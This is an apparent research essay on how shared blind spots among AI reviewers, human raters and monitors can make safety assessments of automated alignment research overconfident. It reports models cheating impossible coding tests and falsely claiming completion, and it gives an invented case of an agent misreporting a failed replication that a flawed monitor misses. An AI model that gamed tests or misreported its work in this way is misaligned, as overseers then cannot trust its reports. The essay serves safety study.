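Even a few bad labels can create a large apparent correlation between the errors of accurate judges. Suppose that 4% of the labels in a two-way choice are wrong, and that judges make real mistakes independently, about 4% of the time. Each judge will seem to be wrong 8% of the time, like the frontier models on RewardBench, and their errors will have an apparent correlation of about 0.43. The correlation between one of these judges and a judge that is wrong a third of the time would be only about 0.1. This is uncomfortably close to the pattern Hossain and colleagues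 found. They tested their small models by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But small models make so many real mistakes that bad labels barely change the correlation, so the test is weak evidence about the frontier models.

We can't tell how much of the 0.56 is real, because we don't know the share of wrong labels in those 400 pairs. Unless someone has checked the labels, a correlation that rises with accuracy is weak evidence of shared blind spots.

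Another problem with Kohli's key is that it records only the most common human opinion. On 22 of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the labellers had chosen the "correct" label. The other 29 pairs are still far more than we would expect if the judges' errors were independent. On about half of the 51, the judges saw a contradiction where people didn't, which may reflect a stricter use of the word. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

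The same paper's comparison with people is much less reliable. Kohli estimates that human panels would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the models. But Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, as if the labellers were interchangeable, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The answer key also favours people because it is their own majority opinion, and most of them can't be wrong on an item where more than half agree. The result therefore doesn't show that human reviewers are more independent than AI ones.

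### Planted errors in code and papers

Experiments with planted errors avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter knows what is wrong. They are also much closer to the work of a reviewer, who has to look for flaws in a long document without knowing whether it has any.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI reviewing systems, including GPT-5.5, several Claude and Gemini models, and two commercial tools. Some of the systems were the same model with different settings. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so the others found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. Running the same model three times turned up no new errors.

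Litvak concludes that the systems' errors are only partly correlated and that pooling the systems works well. The correlation is only partial, but the overlap is still very large. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all eleven, but the actual figure was seven in 100.

All seven of these errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. It seems plausible that AI reviewers would share this blind spot in safety research, where the most important flaw may be an experiment that nobody ran.

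Litvak discarded the first set of errors because the models caught them too easily, so the final set is weighted towards errors that models tend to miss. Litvak used a language model to match comments to errors and didn't check all 100 errors by hand. Pooling also has a drawback, because the eleven systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers and nobody measured how many were false alarms.

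The most relevant experiment for code is in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. In the main comparison, a fresh copy of the same model caught 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 caught 64. The two reviewers missed 65 of the same errors, compared with the 54 that independence would predict, which makes phi about 0.31. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all errors but 69% of those that the fresh copy had missed.

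Two reviewers together missed 86 errors when the second was another fresh copy and 65 when it was GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore helped, but perhaps only because it was a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by each model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Song's figures are rough. A program decided whether each comment matched an error, and it could count a match on the line number alone. The records of the fresh copies' reviews can't be checked against the original output, and Song excluded one run of another same-model condition because its origin was doubtful. Fresh copies caught 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the main comparison uses the run that caught 56.

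The table compares these two experiments with Kohli's panel. The last column multiplies the individual miss rates (for Kohli, error rates).

| Study | Checks | Best single check misses | All checks miss | All would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 28% | 5.1% | 0.004% |
| Litvak, psychology papers | 11 | 29% | 7% | 0.015% |
| Song, code and documents | 2 | 57% | 43% | 36% |

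In all three cases, the checks together let through fewer errors than the best single check. But with nine or eleven checks, they let through hundreds of times more than multiplying the individual miss rates would predict. For Song's two checks, that prediction is only modestly wrong.

Checks that look different from AI review can have the same problem. Agents now write many of the tests for programs, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which tests written by language models concentrated on the mistakes that language models make and neglected those typical of people. Human reviewers may be changing too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the criticisms in different peer reviews of a paper increasingly overlap, even among reviews that a detector doesn't flag as AI-written, so AI use may be only part of the explanation.

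None of these studies tests reviewers on alignment research, and there appears to be no published measurement of how much reviewers' errors overlap in that field. In the closest study, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They focus on how many errors each of twelve systems catches. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Because their miss rates differ, these models can't all miss exactly the same errors, but the weaker two may still miss everything that GPT-5.5 misses.

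Some of the weaknesses depended on what the reviewers could read. In the astrophysics papers, eleven of the twelve systems caught at most 27% of the errors in how a paper described its sources. The twelfth, which always retrieves the cited papers, caught 47%. In the machine-learning papers, several systems caught nearly 60% of such errors without being required to look anything up, apparently because the models already knew the literature. The machine-learning result is mildly encouraging because alignment research is mostly machine learning.

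But Zubeldia and colleagues chose objective errors with a definite location, such as a changed sign or a misquoted number. Errors in alignment research can be much harder to plant or mark. A paper whose benchmark measures the wrong thing, for instance, may contain no incorrect sentence for a reviewer to find.

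## How shared errors produce an overconfident safety assessment

Errors that every check misses end up in the evidence a developer uses to decide whether the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways the safety assessment could then be overconfident, even without any scheming. Individual results may contain unnoticed errors, or the developer may make a mistake in combining results that are all correct.

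### The premises

The overall safety assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one expert's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues want it to show a low risk of scheming and to be calibrated, meaning that if assessors give many models a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% of those models are scheming.

They leave aside sabotage and the possibility that humans and agents together find no way to align the next model. In the second case, the developer at least knows that it has failed, whereas with undetected errors it believes that it has succeeded.

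The argument starts from the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, whereas a fuzzy task lacks them and competent experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, few people could write a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but nearly everyone can tell whether one is there. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

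Bowkis and colleagues then argue that a safety assessment depends on hard tasks of this kind. One such task is measuring the right thing. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure what they care about, but alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They rely on proxies, such as testing whether the model is honest, probing its internals, or experimenting on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much can be inferred from the results about the model the developer wants to deploy.

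Another task is combining evidence when the doubts about different results are correlated. A third is steering the research as a whole, including judging whether it covers enough ground. All eleven of Litvak's AI reviewers missed omissions within single papers, and a gap in a whole body of research could be even harder to notice.

If people's judgement on these tasks is flawed, agents that learn from it will pick up the flaws. The same people then review the agents' work and are unlikely to catch errors that come from their own biases. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects.

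The risk grows as agents take over more of the work. Even their early tasks are less well defined than they look. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does. Once agents also propose the metrics, a flaw in one metric would affect every result that other agents obtained by optimising for it.

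### Why AI-made errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI-made errors to be harder to find.

Agents may make mistakes unlike human ones. In one example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so the same information could leak through channels that no human reviewer would inspect.

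Agents also produce far more research, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to work quickly. The safety assessment then draws on a larger body of evidence, with more hidden connections between results. Since the agents share weights, training methods and data, their results may be more correlated than those of human researchers. Agents may eventually rely on concepts that humans can't follow, leaving human reviewers no way to find the errors.

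Unfamiliar mistakes could also be easier for people to catch. A human reviewer can overlook a human author's mistake because both have the same habits of thought, but a strange mistake may stand out, as the file name would to anyone who looked at it. One of the experts who graded the agents' papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* called the experiments in one paper "bizarre" and had no trouble rejecting it. Unfamiliar mistakes seem most dangerous when another AI system checks the work and finds nothing odd about them, or when the human reads only a summary.

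### Training for human approval

The last reason, and the most important for layered checks, is that developers train models partly on human ratings, so the models learn to produce work that looks right to people. On tasks that are hard to supervise, such work can still be wrong, and training removes only the errors that raters notice.

A simple example shows how this affects the human check. Suppose an agent's research contains 100 errors before training. Human raters miss 10% of the 80 easy errors and 80% of the 20 hard ones, or 24 in all. Suppose training then removes 90% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, matching the rates at which the raters catch them. An AI reviewer with the same miss rates as the human then also checks the work.

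| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| After training | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Of these, missed by a human | 0.8 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Missed by a human and an AI reviewer | 0.1 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

Training has helped somewhat, since about 14 errors now get past the human instead of 24. But the human's miss rate has risen from 24% to 57%, even though the human is exactly as careful as before. A developer who measured the miss rate before training would expect fewer than 6 of the remaining 24 errors to get through.

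Training may give the AI reviewer the same blind spots as the human reviewer. If people rate its reviews during training, it gets no credit for flagging an error they can't see, and the flag may even lower its rating because it looks like a false alarm. In the example, the human and AI reviewers miss errors independently within each group, yet together they let through 43% of the remaining errors. Multiplying the original miss rates would give less than 6%.

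The raters' judgement is therefore a common cause that connects the agent, the AI reviewer and the human who signs off the work. It can also connect AI models from different companies if their raters have the same biases. A developer could easily overlook this, because human sign-off seems to have the least in common with the other checks.

In this example, training lowers the number of undetected errors, but it could also raise that number. If raters prefer a confident conclusion to an honest admission that the evidence is unclear, an agent may learn to draw conclusions it would not otherwise have drawn.

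Bowkis and colleagues infer all this from how training works and cite no measurement of how strongly it affects research. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so the difference is one of degree. The effect should be weaker where a program supplies the training signal instead of a person, but the agent will then be left mainly with errors that the program misses. If an agent is trained against a set of tests, for example, running similar tests afterwards will reveal few of its remaining errors.

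### Ten papers with one assumption

Results can also mislead when none of them is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. The evidence is very strong if the papers are independent, but all ten might rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. They give the example of the persona selection model, a theory about why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the shared theory is wrong, all ten papers could lose their value as evidence at once.

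They don't put numbers on this, but it is easy to do so. Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, the chance that Agent N+1 is scheming is 20%, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each paper reports a test that a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and a scheming model with probability 0.3. Every pass then multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.3/0.9, or one third. After ten independent passes,

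odds of scheming = 0.25 × (1/3)^10 ≈ 0.000004

or about 4 in a million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false. If it is, the tests can't tell the two kinds of model apart, and a scheming model also passes each one with probability 0.9. A safe model passes all ten with probability 0.35 either way. A scheming model does so with probability 0.35 if the assumption is false, but only about 0.000006 if it is true. This gives

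odds of scheming = 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)^10) ≈ 0.025

The chance of scheming is then about 2.4%, nearly 6,000 times higher than the first calculation suggests.

| Papers, all reporting a pass | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
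| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

The first few papers are informative, but those after the fifth add almost nothing. This limit arises in the same way as in the beta-factor model.

This can happen even if none of the papers is overconfident. Suppose each one accounts for the 10% doubt and reports that a scheming model would pass its test 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9). Each paper is then correct on its own. But an assessor who multiplies the ten results together still gets a chance of scheming of about 26 in a million, which is about 900 times too low. The assessor has treated one shared doubt as ten separate ones, which are very unlikely to all prove justified.

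The calculation also shows which further research would help. A study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.25%. The chance would be about 0.27% if five of the original ten papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false. A thousand more papers that relied on the first assumption would leave the chance of scheming at 2.4%.

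These figures depend on what happens when the assumption is false. If both kinds of model would then pass each test only half the time, ten passes in a row would be good evidence that the assumption is true, and the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.008%. An assumption is dangerous when the tests would give reassuring results even if it were false. The remaining risk is higher still if scheming is more common when the assumption is false. If half of models would be scheming in that case, and the overall chance before the tests is still 20%, the chance after ten passes is about 5.9%.

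An assessor could do the calculation correctly if someone had identified the shared assumption and estimated how likely it was to be false. In practice, some connections are obvious, such as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internals, but others are unknown. Bowkis and colleagues trace these connections to three sources: what the agents have in common, biases that human reviewers share, and the methods and concepts of the field. They add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, as with the three specialists in the earlier example.

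The connections between errors can also change. If Agent N+1 learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time. Something similar happened to mortgage securities in 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when American house prices had only risen to estimate how likely mortgages were to default together, and the estimates were far too low once prices fell.

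An assessment based on a few key papers would have fewer connections to work out. But if an agent chooses the papers, the developer has to trust its judgement about which are most important, and that is another task that is hard to supervise.

### The agents' mistakes so far

Research by today's agents offers a partial test of the argument. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper, from a team that included researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about how to describe and control the personas of language models. The other was about how to detect when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model credit to work on each question. Scientists who had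 written the original papers then graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents managed all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but their scientific judgement was poor. They dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, and then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which the expert called "a huge leap".

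The researchers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to reach a better conclusion. These were unintended errors of the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The same leap would be dangerous in a safety assessment, where an agent might run a few weak tests for scheming, find no sign of it and conclude that the model isn't scheming.

On the other hand, the errors weren't hard to spot. The agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the drafts in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. But the reviews listed the decisive flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, responding to fundamental criticisms by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A developer could have AI reviewers without a shared blind spot and still end up with a bad paper if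 nobody fixes the flaws they find.

This is limited evidence that the AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers deserved to be rejected, so reviewers that rejected everything would have done just as well. The human graders had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that most reviewers of AI-written research won't have. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures, but the sample is still tiny.

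*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents write a machine-learning paper without human help. Three failed while the agents were running or evaluating the experiments. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper from the fourth after review by humans and several AI systems. One recurring problem was that the agents fell back on the defaults in their training data. An AI reviewer that has learned the same defaults may not question them.

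Bowkis and colleagues also cite figures from system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when its coding task was impossible. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task 29% of the time. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest.

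These figures also don't measure how often agents make errors in ordinary research. The testers had made the tasks impossible, so they knew that any claim of success was false. Reviewers of alignment research don't have this advantage. Some research questions may have no good answer with the available methods, and these figures suggest that an agent might present one anyway.

### Human science has correlated errors too

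Scientists also share assumptions and make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Belief in it was widespread among nineteenth-century physicists despite a lack of evidence, and they gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. If human science can succeed despite errors like this, perhaps automated alignment research can too.

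Bowkis and colleagues reply that physics recovered because physicists could test their ideas and discard the bad ones. This process has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Alignment researchers can't safely rely on it, since a developer might deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error in its safety assessment.

This is a good reason to worry about shared errors in alignment research, whether humans or AI agents do it. The claim that AI agents share more errors than humans do is plausible but has much less support. Human alignment researchers belong to a small, young field with many common assumptions, and apparently no one has measured how correlated their errors are. A developer would need to compare the two correlations to choose between human and automated research, but to decide whether an assessment justifies deployment, it only needs to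 know how correlated the evidence in that assessment is.

### Relying on crisp tasks

Perhaps developers could base more of the assessment on tasks they can verify. Engineers who test physical systems already do something like this. They list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and check that the system behaved acceptably in each. Their methods also help them discover situations missing from the list. Developers could use this approach to replace part of the vague question of whether a model is safe with many specific questions that have clear answers.

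This approach would make some errors much easier to find, and it deserves more weight than Bowkis and colleagues give it. But someone still has to judge whether the tests are relevant to how the model will behave after deployment, and no list of situations is complete. The approach also doesn't help with combining correlated evidence, because a thousand crisp tests could all depend on the assumption that the model behaves the same way when it recognises that it is being tested.

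### Discounting AI-written research

People who know that AI-written papers contain errors they can't locate will probably trust each paper less. If so, unreliable research would mostly waste effort rather than cause overconfidence. For example, a million AI-written papers might change experts' minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones.

Cautious experts would probably behave this way, but that solves the problem only if they discount the evidence correctly. Suppose that in the ten-papers example, an assessor divides the odds of scheming by 1.5 instead of 3 after each pass. After ten passes, the estimated chance of scheming is about 0.4%, still well below the correct 2.4%. After twenty, it is less than 0.01%, although the correct figure has hardly changed.

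Discounting each paper separately only delays overconfidence, because agents can always write more papers. The assessor has to limit how far all the papers that share an assumption can together move the estimate, which requires identifying those papers.

### Judging the process as well as the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that people can evaluate work by looking at the output itself or the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, for example, a reader could work through its claims, or could consider the authors' reputation and whether other physicists had reviewed it. Most real evaluation combines the two. An employer's code review might catch innocent bugs but miss ones an employee hid on purpose. The review may still be enough if the employer has good reason to think the employee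 is honest.

Carlsmith suggests using AI systems to help people evaluate outputs, either by breaking a hard question into easier parts or by arguing opposite sides in front of a human judge. It isn't clear how far this can go. He doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI systems debating it. But he is asking only whether people can evaluate work as good as that of the best human experts, which should be much easier than evaluating superhuman work.

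For processes, he suggests studying how an agent's behaviour carries over from tasks people can mark to tasks they can't. Researchers might train an agent on problems of difficulty 1 and see whether it does well on problems of difficulty 2. If it does, they have some evidence about how it will do at difficulty 3, where they can't mark the answers. Tools for examining a model's internals might also show whether the agent is really trying to do the task well.

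Carlsmith is most confident about empirical alignment research, in which experiments can show that an idea is wrong. He compares it to biology and physics, where people have a fairly good record of telling strong work from weak. He is much less confident about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. In his view, a safety case is partly conceptual because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He therefore agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about this task more than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly because he expects automated empirical research to produce better ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

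Bowkis and colleagues see problems with both of his approaches. Debate and similar methods usually combine the answers to smaller questions by logical deduction, and they have no good way to combine correlated probabilities. In studies of how behaviour carries over, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests very well, but if those tests don't measure honesty, its success is little evidence that it can design one that does.

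Evaluating the process would still strengthen a stack of checks because it doesn't depend on reading the paper. A persuasive write-up that misled every reviewer would have no effect on a test of how the agent behaves on other problems. But evaluating the process would be less useful against unintended errors than against scheming, since an agent can try its best and still be wrong. Moving from difficulty 2 to difficulty 3 may also change the kind of problem, from ones that are merely hard to ones on which human judgement is biased. An agent that had learned from human ratings could do well at difficulty 2 and share the raters' bias at difficulty 3.

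Under Carlsmith's plan, automated researchers would also run many of the experiments that test the evaluation methods. Suppose these agents have the same mistaken idea of honesty as the agents whose work the developer wants to evaluate. They could then approve a faulty honesty test for judging the research process, while AI reviewers with the same idea approved the research itself. The two kinds of evaluation would look quite different but fail for the same reason.

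## How an undetected error passes from one model generation to the next

In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, Agent N+1 helps to assess Agent N+2, so an error in one safety assessment can affect the next. They add that if Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, its assessment needs a second estimate, of how likely people are to be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. A mistake in this second estimate could spoil the assessment of Agent N+2 even if Agent N+1 is safe.

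Errors can carry over in three ways. In persistence, an old error survives every new round of checking. In accumulation, each generation adds errors of its own. In amplification, an error makes the next generation's reviewers more likely to miss other errors. The toy models below use illustrative numbers to show how these processes differ over time.

### Persistence, accumulation and amplification

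Suppose each generation re-checks all earlier research with a stack that misses 10% of errors, and its misses are independent of earlier generations' misses. The chance that an error survives five generations is then 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 5% of errors lie in a blind spot that every generation shares. The stack misses all of these and about 5.3% of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The share of errors that survive five generations is

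0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^5 ≈ 0.05

The common-cause floor applies to successive model generations as it does to successive checks. Out of 1,000 errors, the first re-check finds 900, the second finds 47 and the third finds two or three. About 50 remain, but a developer who saw these figures could easily think the research was almost free of errors.

An error can also persist because nobody re-checks it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is a 2026 paper in which six outside reviewers examine Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by scheming. According to the review, the model card says that if a model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous capability, DeepMind assumes any model it develops before the next scheduled test is also below the critical level. The threshold leaves a margin for progress between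 tests, but even a large margin can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing.

Undetected errors can accumulate even if the chance of adding one stays the same in every generation. If each generation has a 2% chance of adding a new error that all its checking layers miss, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

To model amplification, suppose the 2% chance grows by 30% with each generation because existing errors widen the reviewers' blind spots. By the tenth generation it reaches 21%, and the chance of at least one new error over all ten is about 60%. The table also includes the opposite case, in which better reviewers reduce the chance by 30% with each generation.

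| Generations | Chance stays at 2% | Chance grows by 30% | Chance shrinks by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 16.9% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 59.9% | 6.3% |

After three generations the columns are still close, so a developer could not tell from a short record which case applied. Over many generations, the total chance of an error never exceeds about 6.5% if the chance shrinks by 30% each generation, but an error becomes almost certain if the chance stays at 2%.

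The 60% figure also assumes that a flaw is present from the start, such as a faulty metric that people gave the first agent, because an error can't widen a blind spot before it exists. If the series starts without any error, and the chance of a new error grows only after the first one gets in, the chance of at least one error in ten generations is still 18%. Amplification then affects only how quickly more errors follow the first.

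### One honesty test, three generations

An invented example shows how all three processes could arise from a single mistake.

Agent 1 has to find out whether Agent 2 is honest. It writes a test of factual questions in which a simulated user pushes for a false answer, and it scores how often the model resists. The test measures whether a model sticks to facts that anyone can look up. In a research agent, it matters more whether the model reports truthfully on its own work, such as whether an experiment failed, and the test doesn't measure this. The agents then choose training methods for Agent 2 by their scores on this test, and the score rises from 70% to 96%. Copies of Agent 1 review the research and find nothing wrong with the code or the statistics, and the developer deploys Agent 2.

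Agent 2 learned to review research partly from Agent 1's verdicts, and papers that used the honesty test had usually passed. Some agents now propose a different test, which compares a model's reports with the logs of its experiments. Scores on the two tests hardly correlate, and because Agent 2 treats the old test as the standard, it wrongly rejects the new one as unreliable. The old test's flaw therefore remains undetected, though the new test could have exposed it.

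Agent 2 then writes the program that will monitor Agent 3's research. The program is based on the accepted idea of honesty, so it looks up factual claims and flags the false ones. When Agent 3 reports that a failed replication succeeded, the program doesn't flag the claim because there is nothing to look up. The overall safety assessment of Agent 3 cites a high test score, favourable reviews and a monitor that found nothing as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three depend on the same mistake about what honesty is.

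No agent in this example is scheming, but the example assumes that everyone overlooks a fairly simple check. If Agent 2 misreported one experiment in ten, a person who compared 20 of its reports with the logs would have an 88% chance of finding at least one false report.

In the example, an error passes through three channels: a flawed metric that agents optimise, reviewers that learn from earlier verdicts, and monitoring code written by the agents' predecessors. The evidence for these channels varies widely.

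### Metrics that agents optimise

The prompt injection experiment by Chen and colleagues is good evidence that optimising for one metric can produce gains that don't carry over to other measures of the same thing. But people chose the benchmarks in that experiment, and Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own metrics only at a later stage of automation. For now, agents optimise metrics that researchers devised, such as "performance gap recovered", which measures how much of the gap between a weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model a training method closes. The step in which later generations adopt an agent's metric is still a prediction.

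Using several metrics would also weaken the channel. Under Chen and colleagues' scoring rule, for example, a method could not win by exploiting a single flawed benchmark. That protection fails if all the benchmarks share a flaw, which is more likely if one agent, or several copies of it, wrote them all.

### Reviewers trained on earlier verdicts

The simplest way for a reviewer to inherit a blind spot is by imitation. If Agent 1 passed every paper with a certain flaw, and Agent 2 learns from Agent 1's verdicts, Agent 2 will tend to pass such papers too. Students don't copy all of their supervisors' mistakes, and in the weak-to-strong experiments by Goel and colleagues, trained students outperformed their supervisors. But a student can still learn a blind spot because, unlike random mistakes, it forms a consistent pattern.

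It also matters whether the evaluator changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a classification of risks from AI systems that improve themselves, distinguishes a fixed but biased evaluator from one whose criteria drift. A fixed evaluator keeps making the same mistake (persistence). If a developer revises the evaluator using work the evaluator previously selected, each round may reinforce its blind spots (amplification). The paper presents amplification as a possibility and does not measure it.

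Developers could try to prevent such inheritance by removing faulty material from the training data. Research on subliminal learning shows that this may not be enough. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
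2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains something other than numbers.
4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers and ask it for its favourite animal.

The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), an open 7-billion-parameter model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training. That share was 2.9% after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats.

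### Does the base model have to be the same?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises their theoretical explanation. If student and teacher start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own weight change during training. The student can therefore pick up a trait unrelated to those outputs.

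Tang and colleagues found in tests on small models that traits can transfer between models with different starting weights, but much more weakly than between models with the same ones. They counted the training runs in which the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student, then measured the gain in those runs. A generation built on a new base model, the model produced by the initial training on text, may therefore still inherit its predecessor's traits in this way, though probably much more weakly.

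| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In these runs, the students learned from the numbers alone. A preference for bears did pass between different models, in 26 of 30 pairs, when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. Developers increasingly use this richer signal in training. In a related comparison of small models, sharing the same starting model gave no consistent advantage. A developer that trained a new base model on its predecessor's probabilities would therefore get much less protection from changing the base model.

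Inspecting the data or testing the teacher would not reliably prevent the transfer either. In some Pythia models, random numbers that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect. The strength of the teacher's preference also did not fully determine how much it transmitted. When the researchers taught teachers the preference with first-person instead of third-person documents, the teachers' preference became stronger, but their students picked up less of it.

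The effect does not seem to require LoRA, a common technique that trains small add-on modules and leaves the original weights alone. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile product of LoRA, and in their experiments it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA.

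But Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on context, which is a more serious limitation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training. With no system prompt the figure was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training. A trait that appears only in a familiar context would be less likely to affect every kind of review, but a test would also be more likely to miss it.

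### When the teacher only judges

A reviewer passes on verdicts, which contain much less information than text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether verdicts can also carry a trait. A neutral model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, judged them. The researchers scored each list by how much this instruction raised its probability under the judge, then used the highest- and lowest-scoring lists to train the first model.

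Training towards the judge's choices usually increased the student's preference for the animal, and training away from them usually reduced it. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. The expected effect disappeared when the judge had to name the list it preferred, as an ordinary AI judge would, and was biased only by its instructions. This is somewhat reassuring, because reviewers of research normally state their verdicts in words. However, judges that had acquired the preference through training still passed some of it on for lions and pandas.

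*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used a method closer to how developers now train models. A small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The model learned only from those scores. In 17 of 46 combinations of model, judge, type of list and pair of animals, the model's preference clearly moved towards the judge's animal. The typical change was tiny, altering the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and the models' actual answers rarely changed.

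These results required a judge built on the student's own base model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another family, or from larger judges, even those of the student's own family. These judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but they gave high scores to different lists, which didn't move the student in the same direction. Kim and Choi also tried judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of twelve combinations showed an effect at the end of training, but in two of those six the student moved away from the judge's preference.

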